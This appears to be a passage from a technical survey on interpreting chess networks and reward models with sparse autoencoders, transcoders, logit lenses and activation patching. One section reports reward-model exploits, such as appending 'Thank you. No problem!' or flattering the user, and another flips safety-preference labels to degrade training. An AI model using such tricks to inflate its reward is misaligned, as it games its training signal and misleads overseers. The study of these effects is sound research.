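The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. Suppose that h − k is exactly 3 times one direction. The loss is then (3 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 3 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the autoencoder gives a strength of 2.5 instead of 3. The penalty is also the same for one feature of strength 4 as for four features of strength 1. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduced p-annealing, which raises each strength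 in the penalty to a power p that falls from 1 to 0.2 during training. By the end, the penalty is 4^0.2 ≈ 1.3 for the single feature and 4 for the four features, so training favors the single one. A simpler remedy, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths.

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between squares or words, and MLP layers, which process each square or word separately. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output y from its input x:

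z = TopK(W_E x + b_E), ŷ = W_D z + b_D,

where z holds the strengths of the features and the columns of W_D are their directions. An autoencoder's features describe what the activations contain at one point in the network, while a transcoder's features describe a step of the computation. That makes it easier to trace how one feature activates another.

### An answer key from the board

Nobody knows which features a perfect dictionary of a language model would contain, so researchers usually judge dictionaries by how accurately they rebuild the activations and how few features they use. But a dictionary can do well on both measures with features that people can't interpret. Karvonen and colleagues looked for a better test in two small language models, one trained on written records of 16 million human chess games and the other on records of 20 million random Othello games. Both networks receive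 only a list of moves and predict how it continues, so they are not evaluators. But the chess network predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the position from its activations, so a good dictionary should contain features for the position.

The answer key for chess consists of 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. Othello has 128. For chess there is also a list of strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. A feature counts as "on" when its strength exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. How well it matches a property depends on its precision P (how often the property is present when the feature is on) and its recall R (how often the feature is on when the property is present), which combine into

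F₁ = 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose a feature is on in 100 positions, and 90 of them have a white knight on f3. If 300 positions in the whole sample have a white knight on f3, the feature's precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.3 and its F₁ score is 0.45.

The first metric, coverage, takes the best-matching feature for each property and averages the results over the set G of properties:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_i F₁(fᵢ, g).

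The second metric, board reconstruction, can use several features to detect one property. In 1,000 games, the researchers identify the features that have a precision of at least 0.95 for each property. In another 1,000 games, they predict that a property is present whenever at least one of its features is on, and compute the F₁ of the predicted board against the real one. The table gives the best scores for pieces on squares.

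| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary of the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In chess, the features together reconstruct most of the board, although the average property has no single feature that matches it well. This can happen if features stand for common arrangements of several pieces. Such a feature has high precision for each piece in the arrangement but low recall, because the same piece also appears in other arrangements. Low coverage is therefore not necessarily a fault, since the network itself may store arrangements. The gap between the features' reconstruction score of 0.85 and the probes' 0.98 is stronger evidence of a fault, because the probes show that the network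 contains the information the features miss. However, the probes had the advantage of training on the answers.

The board metrics also distinguished dictionaries that had looked equally good. Doubling the dictionary size from 4,096 to 8,192 features made no difference by the usual measures but improved the board scores. With p-annealing, ordinary autoencoders scored about as well on coverage as "gated" ones, which need 50% more computation.

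Board-game rankings of dictionaries were meant to help choose dictionaries for language models, but there is little evidence that they do. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 dictionaries of seven types on two language models and compared them on eight measures, including how well they isolate a concept and whether removing features can erase knowledge. One type used p-annealing, but the best type on five of the eight measures was Matryoshka, a newer design that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and was not part of the board-game comparison. A proper test would also score all seven types on a chess network and compare the two rankings, but nobody seems to have published one.

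Two more general lessons from the board did transfer. Matryoshka dictionaries scored slightly worse than others on the usual measures, which confirms that those measures can miss real differences in quality. Simpler baseline methods also beat the dictionaries on several SAEBench tasks, much as linear probes had on the board.

### Features inside Leela

The transcoders with which Monroe and colleagues found forks and pins in Chessformer leave the attention layers unexplained. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split both kinds of layer in a Leela network into features. The strength of an attention feature on square i is

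zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(v·xⱼ),

where xⱼ is the activation on square j, v is the feature's list of weights, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention from square i to square j. Each term of the sum is the contribution of one square, so one can see, for example, that a feature active on h7 owes its strength to a bishop on d3.

To check their interpretations, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each feature in a selected set and measured how often the rule and the feature agreed.

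| What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| Squares one's own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Enemy pieces that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Possible exchanges of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Squares where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Positions the network scores above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Positions the network scores below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

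A precision of 67% is impressive for mating threats, because few squares in ordinary games would meet that rule by chance. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall of some features to splitting, in which several narrow features divide up what the rule treats as one thing. A related fault, absorption, also lowers recall. In a language model, a feature for words starting with S may fail to activate on 5% of them because more specific features cover those words. We can't tell from the table what share of all the features has a readable meaning, since the researchers chose which ones to include.

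The last two rows are the closest to a reward model's features because their rules refer to the score the network outputs. Those rules could therefore be used on a reward model without any knowledge of chess.

Three chess players (rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000) also scored how consistent each feature's activations were, from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced the feature. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and the network's individual neurons 2.05.

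Lin and colleagues then used the features to study a position in which White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The policy head gave this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to capturing a knight with a pawn. To test a feature with strength f and direction d, the researchers change the activation from h to

h + α·f·d,

so α = −1 removes the feature. Removing the feature that marks White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%, so the change inside the network and the change to the input agree.

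The proposed explanation is that the pawn on g2 protects the queen on h3. Removing the pawn feature reduced a later queen-exchange feature, which tracks whether the queen is protected, by 37%, and the network favoured moving the queen as if it were in danger. But when Lin and colleagues suppressed the queen-exchange feature directly, by subtracting twice its strength, the mating move gained only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 from removing the pawn feature. The pawn feature clearly suppressed the mating move, but most of how it did so remains unexplained.

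Another test in the same position supports the interpretation of a feature as marking the squares a black rook defends. Copying the feature onto h7, which the rook doesn't defend, cut the probability of the mating move to 9.3%. This is the expected effect, because the queen's capture would fail if the rook defended the pawn. All these effects are on the policy head, as is the look-ahead discussed in "Following the score through the layers". Learning how the features change a score would require repeating the experiments on the value head.

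### From features to the reward

In a reward model, the product w·dᵢ gives feature i's effect on the score per unit of strength. To account for the whole reward, one also needs the part of the activation that the dictionary misses, ε = h − ĥ:

r = (w·k + b) + Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·ε.

If a feature for apologies has w·d = 0.4 and a strength of 3 in one answer and 0 in the other, it accounts for 1.2 points of the difference between their rewards. If everything else is equal, the predicted probability that the apologetic answer is preferred is σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77.

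The formula is exact for a dictionary of the final activations. For an earlier layer, the gradient g of the reward with respect to that layer's activation takes the place of w. The product fᵢ(g·dᵢ) is then a first-order estimate of the effect, which is less reliable for large changes because the later layers are not linear. The gradient is necessary for Chessformer even at the last layer, because its value head is more than a single list of weights.

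The term w·ε can be large even when the autoencoder's total error is small, because the autoencoder minimises error over all directions, while only error along w affects the reward. It therefore helps to feed the rebuilt activations to the reward model and check that the differences in reward remain. *SteerRM* (2026) runs a check of this kind before it applies dictionaries from a base Llama model to a reward model.

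*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 forum study of a seven-billion-parameter reward model, found that dictionaries for later layers were harder to interpret and reconstructed the activations less accurately. This is inconvenient because the formula is exact only at the end of the network.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, remove the error term by building the dictionary into the reward model. Their design, SARM, starts with a TopK autoencoder trained on the middle layer of a Llama model, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features describe whole sentences rather than words. They then discard all the later layers and compute the reward directly from the features' strengths at the end of the answer:

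r = Σ zᵢwᵢ.

Training on preference pairs adjusts the weights wᵢ and the layers below the autoencoder, while the feature encoder stays fixed. The result is an exact sum of terms, like Stockfish's old evaluation, but its terms have no names until someone interprets them.

The largest version scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for an older Skywork model with nearly twice as many parameters. Computing the reward as a sum therefore doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy, though the best Skywork model still scores far higher. A version with a randomly initialised encoder scored 68.4%. Its reward is also a sum of terms, so additivity alone doesn't make a reward model readable.

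### Naming a reward model's features

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name each feature after reading passages that activate it. A feature called "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, and features for calculations and ethical considerations have positive weights. These signs are plausible, but the names are imprecise. One passage listed for "ethical considerations" is the stock phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature may respond to polite closing lines, which would make its positive weight much less reassuring.

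To test control over the reward, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else. Part of this result is guaranteed, because changing a feature's weight can affect only the answers in which that feature is active. A difference between the effects on good and bad answers to the same safety prompts would be informative, but the researchers pooled the bad answers with all the answers to other prompts, so a change in the bad answers' rewards might not show.

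The forum study tested its names for features by writing new texts. It ranked the 32,000 features of a layer by the gradient estimate, removed the top 300 one at a time, and interpreted the ones with the largest effects. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one answer's reward from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features suggested ways to fool the reward model. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward considerably, as did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong.

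Web addresses lowered the reward, apparently because they were more common in rejected answers in the training data. A reader of the study counted 940 pairs in Anthropic's data where only the rejected answer contained "https://" and 199 where only the preferred one did. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these pairs with the web address as its only feature would subtract ln(940/199) ≈ 1.55 points for an address. But removing the five most important address features didn't bring the reward back to that of an answer without an address, so the labeled features explain only part of the penalty. Features for famous names and films also had large effects, but attempts to use them to change the reward of new texts failed, which suggests that these features were mislabeled.

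Another reader asked whether reading answers with high and low rewards would have revealed the same tricks. The forum study didn't make that comparison. The reply was that features also isolate an effect. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may also remove the final full stop, and the features can show that this changed too. That would be an advantage over rewriting answers, provided the features are labelled correctly.

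Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested features through the training data. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 pairs concerned with safety and learned a dictionary of 16,384 features from the activations. With aᵢ⁺ as the total strength of feature i in the preferred answers and aᵢ⁻ as its total in the rejected ones, they score the feature by

sᵢ = (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)/(aᵢ⁺ + aᵢ⁻ + C),

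where C is the average of aᵢ⁺ + aᵢ⁻ over all features. The constant prevents rare features from getting extreme scores. With C = 100, totals of 300 and 100 give a score of 0.4, while totals of 3 and 1 give 0.02.

GPT-4o rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the 32 features rated 5 made up the final set. On 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. This is good agreement, but the raters saw the same passages and judged only whether a feature concerned safety, which is much easier than saying exactly what it responds to.

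Shi and colleagues then used the 32 features to find the pairs in which the preferred answer was most clearly the safer one. They reversed the labels of these pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows how the smaller, one-billion-parameter model performed on an earlier version of RewardBench after they reversed 5% of the labels.

| Pairs with reversed labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
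| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random pairs | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Pairs with the largest difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Pairs chosen by the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features identified pairs from which the reward model learns about safety and little else. Reversing just 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered the safety score from 92.3 to 83.1, while removing the pairs ranked worst using the features raised it only to 94.2 at best. However, GPT-4o might have found equally good pairs by reading the answers, which Shi and colleagues didn't test. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes a related control for a different task, training the same classifier once on sparse features and once on the raw activations.

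### Good reasoning or a finished answer

A feature can separate good answers from bad ones and still be mislabeled. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on a Llama model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning. The Llama model was an ordinary language model, not a reward model. They kept the features that best separated the two groups and measured the separation by the silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly distinct ones. The score was 0.79 for the selected features and 0.005 for all 16,384. This result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the selected features represent good reasoning.

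Nagilla and colleagues conclude from their controls that the selected features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete, and that the 0.79 comes from fitting and selecting features on the same solutions. Of the good solutions, 99% put the final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones, and the good ones were also much longer. A classifier given only the length, whether the solution had a box and whether its reasoning section was closed ranked a random good solution above a random bad one 70% of the time. A classifier based on word counts did so 83% of the time, or 75% on held-out solutions. A dictionary trained on ordinary text hardly separated the groups, even after the same kind of selection.

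"Mostly" may be too strong. The word-count classifier did just as well after the researchers removed digits and the words that mark a final answer, so the vocabulary must differ in other ways. Perhaps the problems differed in difficulty, or the reasoning was better. The estimate of 70% also varied widely between splits of the data. Comparing right and wrong solutions that are all finished would directly separate correctness from completeness.

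### Doing without written rules

The decomposition transfers to reward models unchanged because it needs only activations. A reward model's linear head also makes the features' effects easier to add up than in Leela. Checking features against written rules transfers only for properties that a program can detect, such as a web address or a boxed answer, because nobody can write a rule that decides whether an answer is, for example, condescending.

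The usual substitute is a language model. A feature name such as "condescending" should at least predict which new texts activate the feature, but GPT-4o's names for SARM's features didn't have to pass this test. In SAEBench's stricter procedure, a language model describes a feature from some examples and then has to predict which other texts activate it. If the test texts that don't activate the feature are random, a vague description such as "gives advice" may pass, so the test should include texts that nearly fit the description.

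Errors by the language model also matter more for rare properties. Suppose that 1% of answers are condescending and that the language model recognises all of them but also flags 2% of the others. A feature that is on for exactly the condescending answers would appear to have a recall of only 34%, because about two thirds of the flagged answers are false alarms. In chess, a low recall means that the feature and the rule differ, since the program makes no such errors. For a reward model, people would first have to check a sample of the flagged answers to estimate the rate of false alarms. Lin and colleagues found that language models struggled to interpret Leela's features even when told which squares were active. Language models are more familiar with text than with chessboards, but this finding is still a reason for caution where no rule can catch their mistakes.

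Removing a feature measures its effect on the reward even if the feature has no name. It can't show that a name is right, and it can understate the effect when other features carry the same information. In Leela, three features in different layers pass on the bishop's control of h7. Cutting their link to the bishop lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.8% to 23.4%, while subtracting twice their strength lowered it to 0.7%. The larger intervention may push the activations outside the range the network normally produces, so neither figure is clearly the true effect. SARM avoids this problem because no layers follow its features.

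Deliberately changing the training data comes closest to a real test of whether a feature's name is correct. One could add pairs in which people prefer the condescending answer, retrain SARM, and see whether the weight of its supposed condescension feature rises. Shi and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they tested 32 features together, so some of the names could be wrong without affecting the result. Every test also requires training a new reward model, and retraining may change the activations so much that the old dictionary no longer fits them.

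## Following the score through the layers

Two further methods track how a network's output changes from layer to layer. The logit lens reads a provisional output after every layer, and activation patching measures which activations the final output depends on. Researchers used both methods on Leela and found that middle layers often favour a winning move that the final output doesn't select. This finding is about the policy head, so it applies only indirectly to evaluators. Both methods can also be applied to reward models, but it is much harder to tell which layer of a reward model was right.

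### Reading the output early

An output head normally reads the running total of the layers' outputs only after the last layer. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist proposed applying it to the totals after earlier layers too. For a language model with output matrix W, the reading after layer ℓ is

logits_ℓ = W·norm(h_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the running total and norm is the model's final rescaling step. This is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

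*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out two limits of applying the head to earlier layers. The head is fitted to the format of the last layer's activations, and earlier layers may store the same information differently. The reading is also only correlational, because it doesn't test whether later layers use that information.

Leela needs a modified lens because it rescales the total after every addition. Sandmann and colleagues set the outputs of all later layers to zero, keep the rescaling steps, and apply the policy head to the activations of all 64 squares. To test whether the readings were meaningful, they played them against each other at chess. With the layers numbered from 0 to 14, the readings after layers 5, 10 and 13 had Elo ratings of 993, 1082 and 1670, and the full network had 2268. The readings therefore contain chess skill, and most of the improvement comes in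 the last few layers.

The table tracks two puzzles through the network's layers. In one, a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in two moves, but the network ranks a quiet queen move higher. In the other, a rook sacrifice wins the enemy queen, but the network ranks a king move higher.

| After layer | Queen sacrifice | Quiet queen move | Rook sacrifice | King move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 53.3% | 0.02% | 62.8% | 0.3% |
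| 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% | 82.7% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% | 80.7% | 6.2% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 50.8% | 30.4% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% | 31.6% | 53.0% |

### Future moves in the activations

The lens can't show why the middle layers favoured the sacrifice. They might have calculated the checkmate, or they might simply favour captures that give check. Telling these two explanations apart requires an intervention.

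To use activation patching in chess, a researcher pairs a puzzle position with a copy in which a small change, such as an extra pawn, spoils the winning move. While the network processes the original position, the researcher replaces the activation of one square in one layer with the corresponding activation from the changed position, then runs the remaining layers. If the winning move becomes less likely, the replaced activation carried information the network needed.

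*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner and colleagues, used this method to argue that Leela's policy network looks ahead without any search. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and its principal variation. They kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. To choose the changed positions, they generated many random changes of one piece or square and picked those that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, because such changes should matter much more to a player who calculates than to one who relies on general impressions.

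In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. In early layers, patching had the largest effect at h6, the square where the two positions differed. In middle layers it had the largest effect at h4, where the rook would land on the third move, and in late layers at g6, where the knight was about to go.

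The pattern held across the data set. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's target, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also found an attention head in layer 12, called L12H12, that seems to pass the information back. An attention head has a 64×64 grid of weights that determine how much information each square takes from every other square. In L12H12, the weight from the third move's target to the first move's target was often large. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe also predicted the third move's target square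 with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

This is good evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them in some hard puzzles. It doesn't show how the network finds those moves, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

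Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captures on the target square of the first move and the player then moves elsewhere. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect when patched. Cruz also traced look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, although probes for the seventh did only somewhat better than probes on a random network. In a set of 609 puzzles with an alternative line, changing the squares in one line often made the network switch to the other. Leela therefore seems to consider more than one continuation, but the mechanism depends heavily on the kind of puzzle.

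### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the winning move is the network's top choice after some earlier layer but not in its output. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required the network to assign over 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves have been played, so it can follow the winning line after the first move.

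In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The mate in one that the network of Lin and colleagues underrated was also replaced by a safer-looking move. The change happens very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the attention part of the last layer, so the final MLP layer must displace it.

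To check whether look-ahead had failed, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. For the queen sacrifice in the table, zeroing the single L12H12 weight lowered the move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

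They conclude that look-ahead works normally in these puzzles and that the network computes the solution but doesn't use it. The evidence for look-ahead is strong, but the evidence that it produced the middle layers' choice covers fewer cases. Among 2,068 forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first after layer 13, zeroing the L12H12 weight removed the move from first place in 29.9%. Also zeroing the matching weight in a second head raised this to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds on how often look-ahead produced the choice, because the information can take other routes. Still, in more than half of the puzzles the middle layers may have favoured the sacrifice for a simpler reason, such as a tendency to rate checks and captures highly.

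What displaces the winning move? As described under "Explaining a score by human concepts", Sandmann and colleagues measure how much the moves favoured by each layer would raise or lower a concept. Early and middle layers favour threats against the opponent. Later layers increasingly favour a safe king and fewer threats from the opponent. To test whether this caution causes the forgetting, they changed the activations to

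h + α·‖h‖·g/‖g‖,

where g is the average direction in which the activations would have to move to increase the network's preference for a concept, and ‖h‖ is the average size of an activation. With α = −0.5 the network cares less about the concept, and the added vector is half as long as a typical activation, which is a large change.

Steering against concern for the opponent's threats in layer 13 solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it produced 519 new solves and 129 new failures, raising the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Steering along random directions, tuned in the same way, helped much less, so concern for the opponent's threats contributes to the errors.

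But steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the separate set that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. If steering only uncovered solutions that the network had already found, it should have solved few of the puzzles that no layer had. Part of the gain must come from making the network favor riskier moves, which this test rewards.

The late layers generally help, since removing the last one lowers the network's rating by about 600 Elo points. The training targets don't favor the cautious move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the winning move received 93.1% of the visits on average. They suggest that such positions most likely never came up in training, and that the network applies a habit that is sensible in ordinary positions.

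### The value head in the same positions

For 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher win probability to the position after the winning move than to the position after the network's top-ranked move. But in the puzzle position itself, before either move is played, the value head's estimate also fails to reflect the win. The comparison therefore does not show that the value head has already found the answer and the policy head fails to use it.

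| | Win | Draw | Loss | Win after the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

The expected score E is therefore about 0.43 for the forgotten puzzles, slightly worse than even, although the player has a winning move. In the rook-sacrifice puzzle, the value head gave the player a 71.8% chance of losing before the sacrifice and a 99.5% chance of winning after it.

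The two heads are more consistent than this suggests. If the policy head chose the next move, the win probability of a position should equal the average over the positions that follow, each weighted by the probability π(m) of the move that leads to it:

V ≈ Σ π(m)·V(after m).

Sandmann and colleagues computed this average for the forgotten puzzles and got 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. The winning move has a probability of 16.9% and leads to a win probability of 75.7%, so it contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points. The value head thus scores the position roughly as if the next move were sampled from the policy head and would usually miss the win.

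The value head is trained on games played with search, and the training search prefers the winning move in 99.4% of these puzzles. Most such games would presumably end well for the player, so 21.6% looks like an error even as a prediction of how games played with search would end.

Scoring a finished answer, as a reward model does, resembles scoring the position after a move, which the value head did well. Forgetting in Leela is mainly a failure to choose the right move, whereas a reward model doesn't choose words. Sandmann and colleagues read the value head only at the output, so they don't establish whether an evaluator's score can be right in a middle layer and wrong at the end. The natural next experiment would be to apply their lens to the value head, and the result would bear directly on reward models.

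### The layer sum in a reward model

Nadaf adapted the same tools for reward models in the *reward-lens* library. In a model with 32 layers, the running total at the last token, before the final rescaling, is

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₃₂ + m₃₂,

where e is the activation that enters the first layer, and aℓ and mℓ are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of layer ℓ. Multiplying by the reward head's weights w gives

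r = w·e + Σ(w·aℓ + w·mℓ) + b.

This is the reward-model version of direct logit attribution, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes for language models. Summing the terms only through layer ℓ gives a provisional reward, called the "reward lens".

The sum is exact only without the final rescaling. In Llama models, this step divides h by its size s and multiplies each number by a fixed factor, which one can fold into w. For a single answer, every term is divided by the same s, so the terms' shares are still correct. But s usually differs between two answers. If a component contributes 6 to both totals, and s is 2 for one answer and 3 for the other, it contributes 3 to the first reward and 2 to the second. The difference is 1, but the simple sum gives 0. Nadaf leaves the rescaling out of the sum and reports that including it hardly affects the results on depth below.

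Nadaf tested two reward models from 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, on about 695 answer pairs from RewardBench. The depth of a preference is the point, as a fraction of the network's depth, where the difference between the two answers' provisional rewards first reaches half its final value. The table gives the average and standard deviation of this depth across pairs.

| Pairs testing | Skywork | ArmoRM |
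|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

In Skywork, preferences form at around the 29th of 32 layers, much as Leela gains most of its strength late. The earlier layers may still matter, since they may prepare information that only the last layers align with w. ArmoRM's results are harder to interpret because the lens uses the plain average of the model's objectives instead of the prompt-dependent weights, so its readings may not track the model's output score.

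The depth of a computation may also vary within a single model. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes a player's rating as an input. Raising that rating from 700 to 2500, with all weights unchanged, increased the average depth of the attention heads that affect a knight fork by 0.88 layers. A logit lens showed the same trend. In a reward model, the depth of a computation may similarly vary with the kind of prompt.

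### Concept directions

Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts from the activations of contrasting answers. A direction's alignment is the cosine of its angle to w, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. To test for a causal effect, Nadaf added each direction to the activations in doses from −2 to 2 and measured the slope, which is the change in reward per unit of dose. The table gives the results for Skywork, and its last column is the slope divided by the alignment.

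| Concept | Alignment with w | Slope of the reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The nearly constant ratio suggests a simpler explanation for the straight dose-response lines than the one Nadaf gives. Anything added to the running total reaches the reward head, which multiplies it by w. The reward then changes in a straight line, at a rate proportional to the alignment, even if the direction has nothing to do with the concept. Nadaf takes the straight lines as a strong sign that Skywork represents these concepts as linear directions, but the experiment mostly measures the alignment a second time, even though it intervenes on the network.

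Confidence and hedging both raise the reward, which is also odd because they are close to opposites. The six directions may share something else, such as a general difference between the contrasting sets of answers. In ArmoRM, no alignment exceeded 0.080.

The study's bias probes are inconclusive because each rests on one to three pairs of answers. In them, Skywork gave confident wording a lower reward on average, while the direction for confidence raised the reward. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs for each bias.

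### Attribution against patching

The layer sum takes about ten seconds per pair of answers, while patching all 64 attention and MLP parts takes about half an hour, so the sum would save time if it predicted the result of patching. It might not, because a part can also affect the reward by changing what later parts do. Suppose that part A adds 1 to the reward directly and also causes a later part B to add 3. A's term in the sum is 1, but removing A lowers the reward by 4. If instead A adds 3 directly and B adds 3 only when A's contribution is missing, A's term is 3, but removing A leaves the reward unchanged.

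Nadaf ranked the 64 parts by the size of their attribution and again by the size of their patching effect, using one pair of answers for each of three dimensions. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings had the same order, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

| Pair testing | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
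| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In Skywork's helpfulness pair, attribution ranked the last MLP layer highest, at 5.60 reward units, while patching ranked the first MLP layer highest, at 30.31. Patching the late MLP layers had almost no effect. Nadaf explains this as redundancy, in which parallel paths compensate for the loss of a late layer.

This explanation can't be right for the last MLP layer. Only the final rescaling and the reward head come after it, so nothing later could compensate. If patching replaced the layer's output at the last token with its output for the other answer, the reward should change by roughly the amount calculated by attribution.

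This may be due to how the library handles answers of different lengths. It copies activations position by position along the length that both texts share. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its own activation, and the reward head reads only that token, so patching the last MLP layer doesn't change the score. Patching the first one still does, because later attention layers carry the altered activations from the other tokens to the last. If the preferred answer is shorter, its last token receives an activation from the middle of the other answer.

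The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average difference of 6.4 between the answers in Skywork's helpfulness pairs. Mismatched words could also explain this effect, because inserting the first layer's outputs for one text into a different text may scramble the second text.

The negative correlations are weak evidence about reward models because they come from one author and six single-pair comparisons, and they depend on the choice of statistic. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation was +0.42, while the rank correlation was +0.125. No independent replication seems to exist. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes activation patching to confirm which parts of a reward model handle rare kinds of preference, but reports no experiments. Nadaf's advice to check any causal claim by intervening is still sound, because the examples with A and B don't depend on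 these data.

### Looking for forgotten preferences

The reward lens and the layer sum transfer to reward models unchanged. Patching transfers too, and preference pairs provide inputs to compare, but most pairs differ in far too many words to give a clear result. Pairs of equal length that differ in one word or number would avoid this problem. The look-ahead finding doesn't transfer, because a finished answer has no future moves.

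The forgotten puzzles show that a network can compute a solution and still not act on it. This lesson transfers to reward models as a hypothesis. Sandmann and colleagues cite two similar findings in language models, where late layers overrode correct answers that were readable in middle layers. In one study the prompt contained false examples, and in the other the cause was a tendency to agree with the user. Developers build reward models from such language models, so late layers could also override a correct reward.

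Testing this requires known correct answers to judge whether the earlier preference was right and the final one wrong. The chess experiments used such answers at every stage.

| Stage | What the puzzles supplied | Counterpart for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Defining "forgotten" | One clearly winning move | A question with one checkable answer |
| Choosing the comparison input | A small change that spoils the move | A changed word or digit that makes the answer wrong |
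| Knowing where to patch | The squares of the winning line | The words that contain the decisive step |
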